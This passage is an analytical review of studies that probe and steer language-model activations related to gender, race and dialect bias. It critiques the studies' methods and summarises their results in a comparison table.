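*It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field's study of office writing, found no detectable effect of names. The study started with 427 requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters. Each request has two versions, one with hedges and "we" and the other more direct, based on research on how women and men tend to write. Human raters judged that 57 of 60 sampled rewrites still asked for the same thing as the original.

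The study compared replies from GPT-4, Gemma 2 27B, Mistral 7B and a small Llama model. Phrasing associated with women tended to produce replies that were easier to read and used shorter words, especially for emails and job applications, although not every measure differed in every model. The replies were also less formal. The main comparison reports the direction and statistical significance of these differences but not their size, so it is unclear how much a user would notice.

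In a second experiment, each request also asked the model to sign off with a common male or female name. The phrasing had about as large an effect as before. The name had no significant effect, even though probes on Llama could detect it with an accuracy of 0.717 (compared with 0.988 for the phrasing).

Van Koevering and Field suggest that the name is more weakly encoded and so has less influence. But they averaged activations over the whole prompt, which dilutes a single name much more than a style that runs through every sentence, so the lower accuracy may come partly from the probe's input. The name probe could also have learned some of the individual names, because there were only ten per gender and they describe no test on names left out of training.

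They also propose that models may treat the phrasing as a sign of gender and respond with a stereotype. The name experiment counts against this. If the model's representation of the user's gender caused the simpler replies, a female name should have had some effect. A more direct explanation is that the model responds to the phrasing itself, since "maybe we could draft this together" is a more casual request than "draft this". This would still disadvantage women who write this way, even if the model never represented their gender.

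The models may have copied the style of the request. Van Koevering and Field found evidence against this, since prompt style explained at most 8% of the variation in reply style, and prompt complexity explained at most 34% of the variation in reply complexity. However, most variation between replies comes from their different subjects. If phrasing accounts for only 3% of the total variation, copying could explain the entire effect of phrasing and still look unimportant by this measure.

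Their interventions show that the phrasing signal can affect the output. When they replaced activations from one version of a prompt with those from the other, the predicted next words changed most for replacements in the first eight layers. But these replacements transferred everything that differed between the prompts. Adding the probe's direction at layer 5 made Llama's writing more hesitant, but only a narrow range of strengths produced coherent text. They do not report whether this steering also made the replies simpler, which was the effect they wanted to explain.

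### Correct answers from neurons that did not cause the errors

Hu and colleagues, who probed for direct and indirect racial cues, also tried to change three models' guesses about race. The models read sentences from hospital notes that mentioned only a patient's language or country of origin, then chose the patient's race from White, Black and Asian. Because the models were asked about race directly, the experiment did not test whether race affects decisions to which it is irrelevant.

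Linear probes identified the race label with 76% to 82% accuracy from indirect cues and 90% to 94% from direct mentions. The models' own answers were sometimes much less accurate. Llama 3.1 8B labeled White patients as Asian in 395 of 537 cases, although the probe on its activations was about 80% accurate across the three groups. The probe had learned from the labels how cues matched races in this dataset, where Russian is the most common language among White patients, while the model had to answer without that training.

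The researchers then looked for neurons (individual hidden units in the MLPs) whose output pointed in the same direction as a racial group's probe weights. They selected up to 20 candidates per group from the last four layers, kept those linked to relevant words, and forced their values to be strongly negative. This corrected all of the targeted errors in Qwen2.5 7B, about 80% in Llama and 75% in Mistral 7B. At four times that strength, 63% of Qwen's answers were no longer valid options.

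The correction does not show that these neurons caused the errors. When Llama mislabeled White patients as Asian, the neurons linked to direct words for Asian people already had negative values on average. This means they were typically making the wrong answer less likely, and the intervention strengthened that effect. Many of these neurons promote words such as "Chinese" and "Asia", so suppressing them may just make the model less likely to answer "Asian", whatever the patient's race. Testing the intervention on Asian patients whom the model had labeled correctly would show whether it improves the guesses or replaces one kind of error with another.

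### Steering toward the user's dialect

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tests whether models continue a text in the dialect it began in. The researchers used a language model to translate tweets from African American English into Standard American English, which gave 17,479 usable pairs. They then gave six models (14 to 70 billion parameters) the first part of a tweet and a choice of two endings, one in each dialect.

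When the tweet began in African American English, Phi-4 chose the standard ending 59.9% of the time. Three other models also chose it more often, DeepSeek-R1 chose each about equally often, and Gemma 3 27B chose the African American English ending 63.4% of the time. On a separate measure, all six models assigned higher probabilities to the standard endings, even after a beginning in African American English. Dialect also affected sentiment classification. The models gave 15% to 53% of tweets a different label after translation.

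To change this, the researchers averaged the differences between activations for the two dialects, again without training a probe. They added the resulting direction in the four layers that mattered most in a patching test. The models then chose the matching ending 18 to 24 percentage points more often after a beginning in African American English. In Phi-4, the share rose from 39.3% to 58.3%. Fine-tuning the models on matching endings raised their shares by only 6 to 12 points. Choices after standard beginnings changed by at most 3 points.

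Three native speakers on the research team also compared continuations of 200 tweets without knowing which came from the steered models. They preferred the dialect in the steered continuation in 73.0% of judgments and in the original in 9.8%. They considered the dialect exaggerated in 5.1% of the steered continuations and 35.2% of the original ones, so steering did not work by exaggerating the dialect.

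Gemma's steering results call for caution. Without steering, Gemma chose the matching ending 63.4% of the time in the first test but 42.9% in the steering test. The tests used different samples, but scores on samples of 2,000 tweets should vary by only about 2 points. Steering raised Gemma's score to 61.0%, still below the 63.4% it scored without steering in the first test. The comparison between steering and fine-tuning is more reliable because both used the same tweets.

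The size of the intervention is also unclear. In the published formula, the vectors added across the four layers have a combined length of at most 1. Activations in Gemma 3 models are exceptionally large, as Karvonen and Marks note, so such a small addition should have little effect. The formula may omit a scaling step. Without the actual size, we cannot tell whether the steering stayed within the natural difference between dialects.

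### Comparing the cases

The table separates three kinds of evidence for each case.

| Case | Decodable by a trained probe? | Does altering the activations change the output? | Does ordinary behavior differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race of a name, mortgages (Tripathy and Buckmann) | Not tested; the group averages differ | Yes, almost all of 32 approvals reversed at up to 40 times the average difference | No, 27.27% and 27.13% approved |
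| Race and gender, hiring (Karvonen and Marks) | Not tested; the group averages differ | Yes, gaps fall below 2.5 points | Yes, by up to 12 points on average with realistic prompts |
| Gender of a sign-off name, office writing (Van Koevering and Field) | Yes, accuracy 0.717 | Not tested | No significant difference |
| Gendered phrasing, office writing (Van Koevering and Field) | Yes, accuracy 0.988 | Yes, but the text is coherent only in a narrow range | Yes, simpler and less formal replies |
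| Indirect racial cues, guessing race (Hu and colleagues) | Yes, accuracy 0.76 to 0.82 | Yes, 75% to 100% of targeted errors corrected | Yes, but the task is to guess race |
| African American English, choosing an ending (*LLMs Silently Correct African American English*) | Not tested; the group averages differ | Yes, 18 to 24 points more matching endings | Yes, most models prefer standard endings |

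Researchers could use Gemma 3 12B to connect the first two rows. They could add a realistic description of a lender to the mortgage applications and check whether a racial gap appears without steering. If it did, they could apply the hiring study's edit and see whether the gap closes. They could also train a probe on some names and test it on others to see whether the race direction captures more than the original 30 names.
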